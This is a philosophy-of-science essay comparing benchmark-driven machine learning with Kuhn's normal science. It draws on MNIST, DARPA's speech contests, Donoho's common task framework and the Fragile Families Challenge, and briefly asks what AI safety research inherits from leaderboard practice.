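# Benchmark-driven machine learning as Kuhnian normal science, and what AI safety research inherits from it

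## What are normal science and a machine learning benchmark?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which researchers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They judge most new methods by a score on a benchmark, a shared test that anyone can run and on which earlier methods already have scores. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, used the term "normal science" for the everyday research of a settled discipline, in which scientists take a framework for granted and solve problems inside it. Several authors have compared benchmark-driven machine learning to normal science. Whether the comparison works depends on exactly what a benchmark consists of and on what Kuhn meant, which was more specific than the phrase "normal science" suggests.

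### Paradigms

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, traces his central idea to a year he spent among social scientists, who openly disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom have that argument. Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers, and instead attributed their agreement to paradigms. A paradigm is a concrete scientific achievement that a community uses as its model for posing and solving further problems, as physicists used Newton's *Principia* and chemists used Lavoisier's work with the balance. An achievement can become a paradigm only if it is good enough to draw people away from rival approaches and unfinished enough to leave them plenty of work.

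Kuhn also used "paradigm" for something much broader, the theories, values, instruments and techniques that a scientific community shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the philosopher Margaret Masterman criticised him for using the term in so many ways, and he replied in a 1970 postscript that distinguished the broad sense (a "disciplinary matrix") from the narrow one (an "exemplar"). He thought the narrow sense was the newest and least understood part of his book. From here on, "paradigm" on its own means an exemplar. An exemplar gives scientists their next problems, techniques for attacking them and a standard for judging the answers.

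Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue over fundamentals, and each writer has to rebuild the subject from the beginning. The study of light was like this until Newton, as was the study of electricity until Franklin. A field gets a paradigm when one school solves something so impressively that most of the next generation joins it and the profession stops reading the holdouts. Researchers no longer have to defend the basics, so they can do narrower and more exact work.

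That narrower work is normal science. Kuhn calls it "mop-up work", and he thinks outsiders rarely appreciate how much of it there is. Newton had treated a pendulum's bob as a single point, mostly ignored air resistance, and left out the planets' pull on one another. These approximations were sensible, but they meant his predictions could match observations only roughly. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their most brilliant work on closing the gap. Newton also had not needed to know the strength of gravity between two unit masses, and a century passed before anyone built an apparatus that could measure it. Experimenters have been refining the measurement ever since. None of these scientists were trying to overthrow Newton's theory, or even to test it.

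### What makes a problem a puzzle

Kuhn compares the problems of normal science to jigsaws, crosswords and chess problems. He sets two conditions that a problem must meet to count as a puzzle.

One feature of a puzzle is an assured solution. If pieces were taken at random from two different jigsaw boxes, very likely nobody could put them together, so failing to do it wouldn't show a lack of skill. Scientists get their assurance from the paradigm. As long as they take it for granted, they can assume that the problems they pick with its help have solutions, and that anyone who fails to find one is at fault.

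The other condition is a set of rules, which must limit both the solutions that count and the steps people may take to reach them. A child or an artist could scatter jigsaw pieces over a table and make a picture, possibly a better one than the picture on the box, but this would not solve the jigsaw. The solver has to use all the pieces, turn their plain sides down, and interlock them without forcing until no holes remain.

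Kuhn's scientific example is a person who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light. The instrument attaches a number to each line of the spectrum, but the builder must also show, from established optical theory, that these numbers are what the theory calls wavelengths. If he can't, his colleagues may decide that he has measured nothing.

Kuhn uses "rules" loosely, to include established viewpoints and preconceptions, and he thinks that scientists often could not state the rules they follow. They learn their trade by working through solved problems, much as a pianist practises finger exercises, and then treat new problems as resembling the old ones. So a community can agree on what counts as good work without a written list of requirements.

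Neither condition requires a puzzle to be important. Kuhn remarks that the really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or the design of a lasting peace, are often not puzzles at all, largely because they may not have a solution. He adds that scientists with a paradigm may lose touch with socially important problems that they cannot state in its terms, or dismiss them as metaphysics or as another discipline's concern. He counts this among the reasons why normal science seems to progress so fast, since scientists select problems that they should be able to solve if they are clever enough.

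### Anomaly, crisis and revolution

An anomaly is a result that scientists have not been able to explain within the accepted framework, and they tolerate a surprising number of them. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit closest to the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but as Kuhn tells it, hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was correct and the mathematics of the application had been wrong. Astronomers also tolerated a known discrepancy in the motion of Mercury. Better mathematics did not resolve that one, and it vanished only when Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory, after a crisis in which Mercury had played no part.

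A crisis, in Kuhn's sense, begins when anomalies destroy scientists' confidence in the framework. An anomaly may do this because it touches a basic principle, because it blocks some practical use (astronomers before Copernicus needed a working calendar), or because it has been around for too long. More and more of the field's best researchers turn to the anomaly, and they propose so many different patches that practitioners can no longer agree on what the paradigm is. Some crises end when ordinary methods turn out to work after all, and others when researchers give up and leave the problem to a later generation. The rest end in a revolution, in which the community adopts a new paradigm and rebuilds the field from different fundamentals. Kuhn insists that scientists give up a paradigm only when they adopt another, and that a person who rejects the old one without a replacement has left science.

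### The case for narrow vision

Kuhn concedes that all this sounds like a set of defects. He says that normal science has "drastically restricted vision", and that scientists often fail to see phenomena that don't fit and are intolerant of other people's new theories. His defence is that this restriction lets people who trust their framework study a small part of nature in detail they would otherwise never have attempted, and build expensive, single-purpose equipment to do it. One of his better examples is the measurement of electrical force. Experimenters who used ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb already believed that particles of electric fluid act on each other at a distance, so he built a special apparatus to measure the force between point charges and found a law.

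Kuhn also defends the narrowness as temporary. He says normal science has a "built-in mechanism" that loosens its restrictions whenever the paradigm stops working well. Scientists then behave differently, and their research problems change. Even their stubbornness helps at that point, because when they face an anomaly they admit is fundamental, they first push the old rules harder than ever to find out exactly where the rules break down.

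Karl Popper, another philosopher of science of the period, held nearly the opposite view. He thought a single reproducible anomaly was enough to reject a theory, and that good scientists keep trying to refute the theories they care about most. Kuhn answered that scientists have not historically worked this way. He also argued that every theory conflicts with some observation at all times, so a scientist who stopped to examine each conflict would seldom get anything significant done.

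Kuhn seems to have the stronger case on the practical point, at least about the moon. But his defence depends heavily on the mechanism, and he admits that he has no general account of what makes an anomaly worth serious attention. He took his cases from the physical sciences, where the mechanism had repeatedly worked. His argument doesn't guarantee that it will work in a field with different habits, and if it doesn't, the narrow vision has no compensating benefit.

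### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a machine learning benchmark into four parts: a task, a dataset in two portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. MNIST is a good example because it is small enough to describe almost completely and researchers used it as a standard benchmark for more than twenty years (Yadav and Bottou, 2019, *Cold Case*).

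The task in MNIST is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a grey 28-by-28-pixel image of handwriting. The task had a practical purpose. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports tests of digit recognisers on these images and also describes a complete system for reading bank cheques, which was already handling millions of them. That system also had to find the amount on the page and then separate the handwriting into characters, which the paper counts among the hardest problems in handwriting recognition. MNIST digits come already separated, scaled and centred. The makers of a benchmark choose one piece of a practical problem and keep it unchanged so that many people can work on the same piece.

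MNIST contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each with its correct label. The images came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had collected neat digits from Census Bureau employees and messier ones from high-school students, and had meant the first group for training and the second for testing. *The MNIST Database* explains that conclusions about a learning method should not depend on which samples are in which set, so LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two groups equally and made sure that no writer appeared in both sets.

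Researchers hold some images back from training so that they can estimate how often the system will err in use. A program that merely stored all 60,000 training images with their labels would make no mistakes on those images, but it could not classify a new one. Performance on the training set is therefore of little interest, as the 1998 paper says.

**The metric.** For MNIST this is the test error, the share of test images that a system gets wrong. More generally, test error is the average loss over the test examples, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a single answer is. For a trained system *f* and *n* test examples, with *xᵢ* for the i-th image, *yᵢ* for its correct label and *ℓ* for the loss, the formula is:

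test error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The usual loss for classifying digits is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose a system misreads 130 of the 10,000 test images. The sum in the brackets is then 130, and dividing by 10,000 gives a test error of 0.013, or 1.3%. The system's accuracy is the remaining 98.7%.

This loss treats all mistakes alike, but a bank would presumably care more about a wrong first digit in the amount than a wrong last one. Reflecting that in the score would require a different loss, so choosing a metric involves judging which errors matter.

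The 1.3% is also only an estimate of the expected error, which is the average loss over an endless supply of similar images. Yadav and Bottou give the common formula for the margin of error, which at 95% confidence is roughly twice the square root of *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*, where *e* is the test error and *n* is the number of test images. For 130 mistakes in 10,000, the margin is about 0.23 percentage points, so the expected error probably lies between 1.1% and 1.5%. Strictly, this holds only if the test images are a random sample and nobody has used them before.

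**The leaderboard.** The MNIST website carried a table of methods and their test errors, with entries from many different research groups. A few of them show how far the numbers moved:

| Method | Test error | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (1998) | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours, on unprocessed images (1998) | 5.0% | 500 |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional neural network (1998) | 0.8% | 80 |
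| Committee of 35 convolutional networks (2012) | 0.23% | 23 |

The top entry on such a list is the state of the art, and a new method normally has to beat it, or come close, to attract attention. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the current best accuracy on MNIST at about 99.87%, or about 13 mistakes. At that level, the benchmark hardly separates one good system from another. Researchers call this saturation, and they have mostly moved on to harder tests.

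The methods in the table have little in common. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixel values. The nearest-neighbour method finds the stored training images most like the new image and copies their label. LeNet-5 passes the image through layers of small pattern detectors, whose settings it learns in training. Its 0.8% also depended on extra training images, which the researchers made by distorting the originals; without them it scored 0.95%. All of this was allowed. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe the general practice as trial and error in which "anything goes" during training, within the limits of the available computing power, so long as the system does well on the test. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, adds that the people who build the models compete with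 one another.

### Two questions

A digit benchmark looks a lot like what Kuhn called a puzzle. It is narrow, it lets skilled people show their skill, and everybody can see who has done best. But Kuhn also required rules for the steps as well as the solutions, and a field that allows any training method may not have rules for the steps.

The other question is whether AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, has adopted this practice. Its researchers now score models on honesty and harmlessness, much as earlier researchers scored them on recognizing handwritten digits. But preventing harm from AI may be less like a jigsaw puzzle, which has a solution, than like Kuhn's example of designing a lasting peace, which may not have one.

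## How did benchmarks come to organise machine learning?

Researchers shared test data long before anyone organised a field around it. In 1959 Bill Highleyman gathered a set of handwritten characters and gave it to other researchers, some of whom were in effect competing to recognise them. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) dates the formal version of this practice to the mid-1980s, when researchers began to submit entries to be scored on a metric the organisers had fixed in advance. The pressure for this change came mainly from American funders, who had stopped believing researchers' own accounts of their progress.

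### The loss of trust

Much of the distrust goes back to John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 Pierce chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation research. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he argued that speech recognition attracted money the way schemes for turning water into gasoline do, and accused the field of glamour and deceit.

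*Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Mark Liberman's (2010) obituary of the IBM researcher, quotes Pierce's letter at length. Besides the insults, Pierce made a serious complaint about method. He thought a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody could build on the result. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. He believed that a machine able to type whatever it heard would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language, which implied that engineers should wait for the science.

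Most of them waited or left. For about a decade, most American groups outside IBM worked on much smaller problems, such as recognising single words from a short list in one familiar voice. Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group kept trying to transcribe general dictation. It compared algorithms on fixed training and test data, using a computer-calculated metric. This answered Pierce's complaint without any new theory of language, since anyone could see which of two algorithms had made fewer mistakes.

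The approach was unpopular at first. Kenneth Church, later one of its champions, was a student at MIT in the late 1970s, and he told Liberman that one of his professors used to say, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Bob Moore heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he was sure the statistical method could not be useful.

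Researchers elsewhere in AI still had generous funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), the agency asked little of them in return. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing programmes, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!", and in 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million. By the 1980s its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged a project partly by whether the speaker seemed confident or was sweating.

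AI researchers could not easily judge their field's work either. They disagreed about whether a program ought to imitate the brain, the mind or formal logic, and their computers could handle only toy examples. Companies then began selling expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a store of facts, for problems that were too hard for these programs, such as medical diagnosis. The market collapsed in the late 1980s, and much of the grant money and many academic jobs disappeared too.

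### DARPA's contests

Koch and Peterson credit the new system to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, who proposed a contest in 1985. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the team with the most correct words would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Liberman credits the method to Jelinek's group, and says that Charles Wayne adopted it when he started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986. On both accounts, DARPA made funding conditional on a practice that, as Liberman shows, an industrial laboratory was already following by choice.

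Researchers now call this arrangement the common task framework. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) lists its parts: a public training dataset, a set of competitors who try to learn a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each rule on hidden test data and automatically reports a score. MNIST was looser because anyone could download its test images.

Wayne held the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of explicit rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as sounds produced by a sequence of hidden states. The model uses recordings to estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won easily. According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, theorists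 had been dismissing such models as "dumb engineering". Everybody knew that the contest's score was crude, because it ignored whether a word mattered to the meaning of the sentence, but two contests did more to change the theorists' view than years of argument had.

DARPA also paid for the data. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of benchmarks, describes TIMIT, a speech collection that came out of the 1986 programme. It contains recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, about five hours in all, with a fixed split between training and test data. The speakers were all native speakers of American English, and most worked for Texas Instruments, so progress on this benchmark meant progress at recognising the speech of people like them.

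Benchmarking was originally meant to reassure funders. The abstract for Liberman's 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science says the method started as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, says that no other kind of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America.

The historian Theodore Porter found that the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis when political pressure put its engineers' expert judgement in doubt. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) applies Porter's account to machine learning. On this account, outsiders demand numbers from people they don't trust, and a weak profession cannot refuse.

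Porter's account does not explain why researchers later chose to test themselves more often. Many hated the evaluations at first and told Liberman's generation that they felt they were back in kindergarten. Church remembers that people who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. In a 2015 talk that Campolo quotes, Liberman compared the work to a gambling game and called its cycles of training and testing "addictive". A researcher could change one part of a system and soon know whether the change had helped, whereas journal reviewers might take months to give a less definite answer.

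The method also suited speech recognition because progress there turned out to be gradual. Liberman's summary, as Donoho reports it, is that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. If a system gets 40% of words wrong and the error falls by a tenth each year, the error rate is 36% after one year and about 14% after ten. Without a common test, nobody could have distinguished most of those yearly gains from luck or salesmanship. The test let DARPA justify paying for decades of work before there was a successful product.

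Other researchers took up the practice without an order from DARPA. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online, and people used it because they could compare their results with earlier ones. Biologists have run CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, since 1994, and Donoho points out that the Pentagon did not start it. By then DARPA and the US standards institute, NIST, were extending the method to many other tasks, including translation and face and fingerprint recognition.

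### From contests to a monoculture

Koch and Peterson divide this history into three eras: symbolic AI (1956 to 1987), when researchers wrote rules for manipulating symbols; benchmarking (1987 to 2011); and deep learning (2012 to 2021). Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. LeNet-5, from the MNIST table, was an early example of such a network.

Koch and Peterson explain the rise of benchmarks by contrasting two ways of judging research. In organic evaluation, a paper passes peer review and then the rest of the field decides, often over years, whether to use it. Researchers weigh its accuracy against other qualities, such as simplicity, cost and how much it explains. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few metrics, and everyone gets a quick, clear answer. Most sciences use both. In microbiology, for example, colleagues can take their time judging a theory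 of how a bacterium behaves, but a treatment based on it needs a clinical trial. Koch and Peterson think AI was unusual because its organic evaluation had never worked well, and formal evaluation largely replaced it.

Benchmarks came to organise machine learning slowly. In the 1990s and 2000s, decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models, which are different statistical methods for making predictions, each had a period of popularity. Accuracy mattered most, but editors and reviewers still asked about other qualities. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could look good even if its final accuracy wasn't the highest. Benchmark tables that reported only accuracy later replaced most of the learning curves.

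According to Koch and Peterson, the field narrowed after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition. Researchers found they could raise scores fairly reliably by using a larger network and more data. For a researcher whose career depends on beating the state of the art, the safe choice is to make a small improvement to the current winner. Larger networks also needed computing power and data that few universities had, so influence moved to companies such as Google and Facebook, which preferred predictable gains to risky exploration. A scientist at Apple told interviewers that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs can't be scheduled.

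According to the study's 2024 title, benchmarking set the stage for deep learning. The later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on deep learning's influence on benchmarking. Its abstract describes a "symbiosis" in which researchers got credit for accuracy, at which large networks excelled. Because nobody could see how these networks reached their answers, colleagues also found it harder to judge them except by their scores. More reliance on scores then favoured still larger networks. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. They grant that it has been extremely productive but object that it discouraged work on alternatives with other strengths.

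Their evidence comes from 45 long interviews with people in universities, companies and government, from archives, and from about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues. They searched the papers for keywords belonging to five approaches and used a statistical method to estimate how many papers on each appeared over time, and when the rate changed significantly. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew rapidly.

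This is good evidence that the field narrowed, and of roughly when. It is weaker evidence that benchmarking was the cause, because benchmarking was already 25 years old in 2012 and several families of methods had flourished under it. Koch and Peterson answer that computers and datasets had been too small for any one family to pull far ahead, and that theory and peer review still had some influence. That seems plausible, but it makes benchmarking only one of several necessary conditions, along with graphics processors and very large datasets, and the publication counts can't show how much each contributed. The counts also cover only the 14 venues, so they would leave out a researcher who took a rival method to a statistics journal.

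### Donoho's explanation

Donoho judges the same practices much more favourably. In 2017 he called the common task framework, combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning, and wrote that the fields where machine learning had succeeded were essentially the ones that had applied the framework systematically. He doesn't count the fields that tried it without success. People may also have set up contests mainly for problems that were already easy to score, in which case some of the success he attributes to the framework would be due to the choice of problems.

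By 2023 he had a fuller account of how the speed comes about. He thinks a field needs shared data, shared code that anyone can run again exactly, and competitive challenges with a metric and a leaderboard. When all three are available online at almost no effort, a researcher who hears of a new result can reproduce it within minutes, change something and post a better score, and others do the same to the new version. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility". To show that each ingredient matters, he considers what happens when a field lacks one:

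| What is missing | What researchers cannot do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Agree on a task and a number to improve | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared code | Build directly on each other's methods | The Netflix Prize and DARPA's biometric challenges |
| Shared data | Work on the same dataset | Clinical research with private patient records |

The Netflix Prize shows that a contest can attract a great deal of work yet bring its sponsor little direct benefit. Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of how its subscribers would rate films, and from 2006 to 2009 it received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. The company released about 100 million ratings and kept about three million secret. It used half of the secret ratings for the running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner, so that nobody could win by repeated guessing against the leaderboard.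 The contest made the underlying mathematical problem popular for years, but Netflix never used the winning algorithm. Donoho admits this in a footnote to his claim that winning methods are essentially ready for immediate deployment.

### Where the explanations conflict

Koch and Peterson agree with Donoho that scored competition sped the field up, but disagree with him about why deep learning came to dominate it. Donoho thinks chance played a large part. He says other methods would have improved similarly with the same billions of dollars and thousands of researchers, and he cites later work in which a cheaper and more explainable design matched the gain that won the 2012 contest. Koch and Peterson think the other methods could not make nearly as much use of graphics processors and huge datasets. Settling this would require giving a rival method comparable money and talent for several years.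 Donoho's example shows that a rival could have won in 2012, but not that it would have kept improving as it grew.

Koch and Peterson also disagree with Donoho about what makes the field fast. They mainly credit the narrow target, because researchers who optimise one number on a task somebody else has chosen can skip slow arguments about what matters. Donoho thinks a target is not enough without open code. DARPA's own programmes could help decide between these views, because Donoho says that some of its challenges let contestants keep their methods secret. If he is right about open code, error rates should have fallen more slowly in those challenges than in open ones of similar difficulty, but he doesn't report such a comparison.

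Since 2023, several leading AI companies have kept their best models and many of their methods private, and their systems have continued to improve very quickly. This is rough evidence against the strong version of Donoho's claim, which requires sharing across the whole field. A weaker version may still hold, since a large company can share code and data freely among its own staff.

Donoho's own example of Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, bears on the monoculture. Seurat had many competitors, but it was the easiest to reuse, and biologists adopted it so quickly that a colleague soon told Donoho he would have to present his data with it if he wanted to be taken seriously. Donoho thinks that ease of use and attractive plots drove this "almost divorced from other considerations", and he doesn't mention a leaderboard. If this is typical, easy copying can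 make a field uniform even when nobody is ranking the methods, and Koch and Peterson may be blaming benchmarks for narrowing that open software also causes. Comparing fields that share data and code, some with leaderboards and some without, would show how much narrowing the ranking adds.

### Rules from outside

Koch and Peterson use Kuhn's term "normal science" for small gains on a leaderboard and treat large jumps as major innovations. In Kuhn's account, scientists take their standards from an achievement they already admire, but in speech recognition the standards came first. DARPA chose the task, the data and the metric, and BBN's hidden Markov model became an example to follow because it won by those standards.

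Companies have since taken over much of this role. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A researcher who studied some 400 institutions that create datasets told AIhub that about 12 of them accounted for at least half of all use in machine learning. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) claims that highlighted benchmarks are now used more for market positioning than for scientific measurement.

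A defender of the comparison with Kuhn could reply that it doesn't matter who wrote the rules if researchers came to accept them as their own. The hourly self-testing, Aha's collection and the protein contest are decent evidence that they did. Outside demands are also nothing new in science, and the astronomers Kuhn described were under pressure to produce a working calendar. However, the people who wanted the calendar did not set a score for ranking the astronomers' theories.

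Campolo suggests "normalizing" instead of "normal", because he thinks benchmarks let researchers set their theoretical disputes aside without resolving them. Two teams can compete on the TIMIT speech benchmark while disagreeing completely about what speech is. In Kuhn's account, scientists usually needed a crisis before they changed their rules, but a funder or a company can change the rules of a benchmark field by paying for a different test.

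## Does benchmark research fit Kuhn's description of normal science?

In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe benchmarks and leaderboards as "normal science with the friction removed". They mean that a researcher who accepts the field's usual methods can improve on them very quickly, while a researcher with a different approach first has to rebuild years of tuning and software to post a comparable score. This seems right, but Kuhn meant more by normal science than fast work along accepted lines. For benchmark research to fit his description, its community has to share achievements that it treats as examples to follow. Its problems need assured solutions, and rules have to limit the steps to those solutions. Its researchers can't be aiming for major novelty, and a failure has to count against the researcher.

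### Is the paradigm the benchmark or the winner?

A paradigm in Kuhn's sense supplies both problems and a model solution, as Newton's *Principia* did for later astronomers. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) calls benchmarks a "research paradigm" that has grown since the 1980s, but a benchmark supplies only the problem. The MNIST dataset, for example, provides images of digits and their labels but doesn't show how to recognise a digit.

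The other candidate is the winning system. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers commit to a "model-type", a family of methods such as neural networks or decision trees, because they take a few great successes as evidence that it will succeed elsewhere. For deep learning, the great success was the 2012 ImageNet contest. The work that followed looks a lot like Kuhn's mop-up. Researchers extended neural networks to problems where other methods were often better, such as causal and logical reasoning, and improved the networks by adjusting their design, for example by changing the mathematical function applied between layers. When a network did badly, they could blame a shortage of data or computing power and keep the basic approach, much as Newtonian astronomers kept the law of gravity when its predictions didn't match the moon's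 observed motion.

Dotan and Milli see one important difference, which is that a model-type is not a theory and contains no hypotheses about the world. This matters only if a paradigm has to contain a theory. Margaret Masterman, who came to Kuhn's book from computer science, complained that he used the word "paradigm" in at least 21 ways. In Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a collection of responses to Kuhn, she argues that his most original idea was that a paradigm can work before there is any theory. She thinks a paradigm is basically an artefact that people can use to solve puzzles. A neural network that has just won a contest fits this description well.

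In the same collection, the historian L. Pearce Williams was unimpressed that computer scientists and social scientists had seized on the idea of a paradigm, and he compared them to a drowning man clutching at a straw. He had a point, because people in a young field have an obvious motive to believe it has matured.

The timeline also complicates the comparison. For about 25 years, between DARPA's first speech contest and the rise of deep learning, researchers agreed on tests but not on an exemplary solution. Kuhn allows that each school in an immature field follows something like a paradigm, and that two paradigms can occasionally coexist in a mature field. But the immature schools he describes could not agree on what counted as a good result, whereas researchers using support vector machines and Bayesian models could compare their results using the same scores.

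So the field seems to have agreed on standards, as a mature science does, well before it had an exemplar. It had one after 2012, when the field began imitating the winning network's solution to the ImageNet problem. If benchmark research has a paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense, it is that problem together with its solution.

### Are solutions assured?

Kuhn's scientists rely on the paradigm for assurance that their puzzles have solutions. Benchmark researchers have usually got that assurance from the fact that people can already do the task, such as reading handwritten digits, transcribing speech or naming the object in a photograph. Many of the language-processing researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) thought that a task should count as solved when a machine matches human performance. Human success at a task proves that a solution exists, but not that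 current methods will find it.

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 had no such proof behind it. Its organisers used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years and interviewed them six times. Contestants had to predict at least one of six outcomes for the children at age 15, such as their school grades, their perseverance, or whether their household had gone through material hardship in the past year. The score compared a model with the laziest possible guess:

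score = 1 − (the model's squared errors, added up) / (the squared errors from always guessing the training average, added up)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average for everybody scores 0. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the contest drew 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, and that all of them did poorly. The best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether an adult would be laid off. A score of 0.23 means that the best model's squared errors added up to 77% of those from guessing the average.

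If the Challenge had been a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, researchers should have concluded that the contestants weren't good enough. Instead, they asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the results would show this only if the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough, and the survey had measured the things that matter. Any of these could be false. A few thousand families is a small dataset by machine learning standards, and how a family fares may depend on things no interviewer asked about. The problem may have no good solution, or the data may lack what is needed to find one. Kuhn says a jigsaw made from two different boxes is not a puzzle for the same reason, that it may be impossible to solve with the pieces given. Yet the Challenge was certainly a benchmark, since it had a task, data, a metric and a leaderboard.

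A leaderboard guarantees a top entry that somebody can try to beat, but not that the problem has a solution. A defender might reply that having a top entry to beat is enough, but a contest to predict coin tosses would have one too.

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist and Hardt's co-author, gives a better explanation of why most benchmarks look solvable. Lotfi and colleagues quote his 2024 comment on Donoho's paper, in which he calls machine learning a "massively parallel genetic algorithm". A genetic algorithm produces many variations on a solution, keeps the best ones, and varies those again. Recht thinks the field works this way, settling on goals where small steps keep raising the score and ignoring goals where they don't.

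This is close to Kuhn's point that normal scientists pick problems they expect to solve. But Newton's theory gave Kuhn's astronomer reason to think, before he started, that the moon's motion was calculable, whereas the researchers Recht describes find out by trying and move on if their results don't improve. Their tasks tend to be solvable partly because they have dropped the others, so the field's record of success is only weak evidence about whether the next task can be solved.

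### Are there rules for the steps?

The comparison is weakest here. Kuhn's instrument builder had to use optical theory to show that his numbers were wavelengths. In a later case Kuhn gives from physics, experimenters observed peaks in the scattering of electrons that at first had no apparent significance. The peaks became measurements of the electron's wavelength only after a theory predicted that matter would behave like a wave, and even then the experimenters had to redesign the apparatus to connect its results to the theory.

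Machine learning researchers have always experimented freely, with only the benchmark to moderate what they do, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of work by Hardt's group. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, calls this "benchmark-driven engineering" and gives the 2012 ImageNet winner as an example. Researchers support a new system with a higher score and with trials in which they remove one component at a time to see how much each contributed. Such trials can show that a component matters, but not why it does.

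Diaz-Rodriguez also describes work that comes much closer to Kuhn's standard. Theorists proved that a network with infinitely wide layers behaves during training like a far simpler linear model, which they can write down before training starts. If this explains anything about real networks, a real network's predictions should stay close to the linear model's early in training and drift away later, and wider networks should stay closer in the early phase. In 2019 Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in ordinary image-recognition networks and found it. They knew from the theory what to expect and did not need to beat anyone's score.

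However, Kuhn's "rules" include commitments to preferred instruments and to accepted ways of using them, and he wrote that paradigms can guide research even where there are no rules. Benchmark researchers do have constraints of this sort. For instance, they are not allowed to train on the test answers. The researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* said that a benchmark gain is the only kind of result they don't have to justify to reviewers. And a researcher committed to neural networks mostly looks for improvements to neural networks.

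A benchmark score also has some theory behind it. If the test images are a fair sample and the system has not seen them, ordinary statistics explains why the test error is a good estimate of the error on new images of the same kind. This meets the instrument builder's requirement, but only for narrow claims about that kind of image. No equivalent of optical theory supports the broader claim that a system can see.

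Hardt describes the arrangement with two phrases borrowed from philosophers. As Campolo points out, one of them, "anything goes," was the slogan of Paul Feyerabend, a colleague of Kuhn's at Berkeley who discussed a draft of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* with him. Feyerabend thought that science had no fixed method and that scientists had made progress by breaking every rule philosophers proposed for them. His view fits the training half of a benchmark well, but the test half has one strict rule and produces a numerical score.

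The other phrase is the "iron rule" of machine learning, which Freiesleben and Zezulka summarize as whatever works, judged by benchmark results. It echoes the "iron rule of explanation" that the philosopher Michael Strevens puts at the centre of modern science in *The Knowledge Machine*. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Knowledge Machine by Michael Strevens* describes his rule as a kind of speech code under which scientists may think whatever they like, for any reason, but must settle their arguments by testing.

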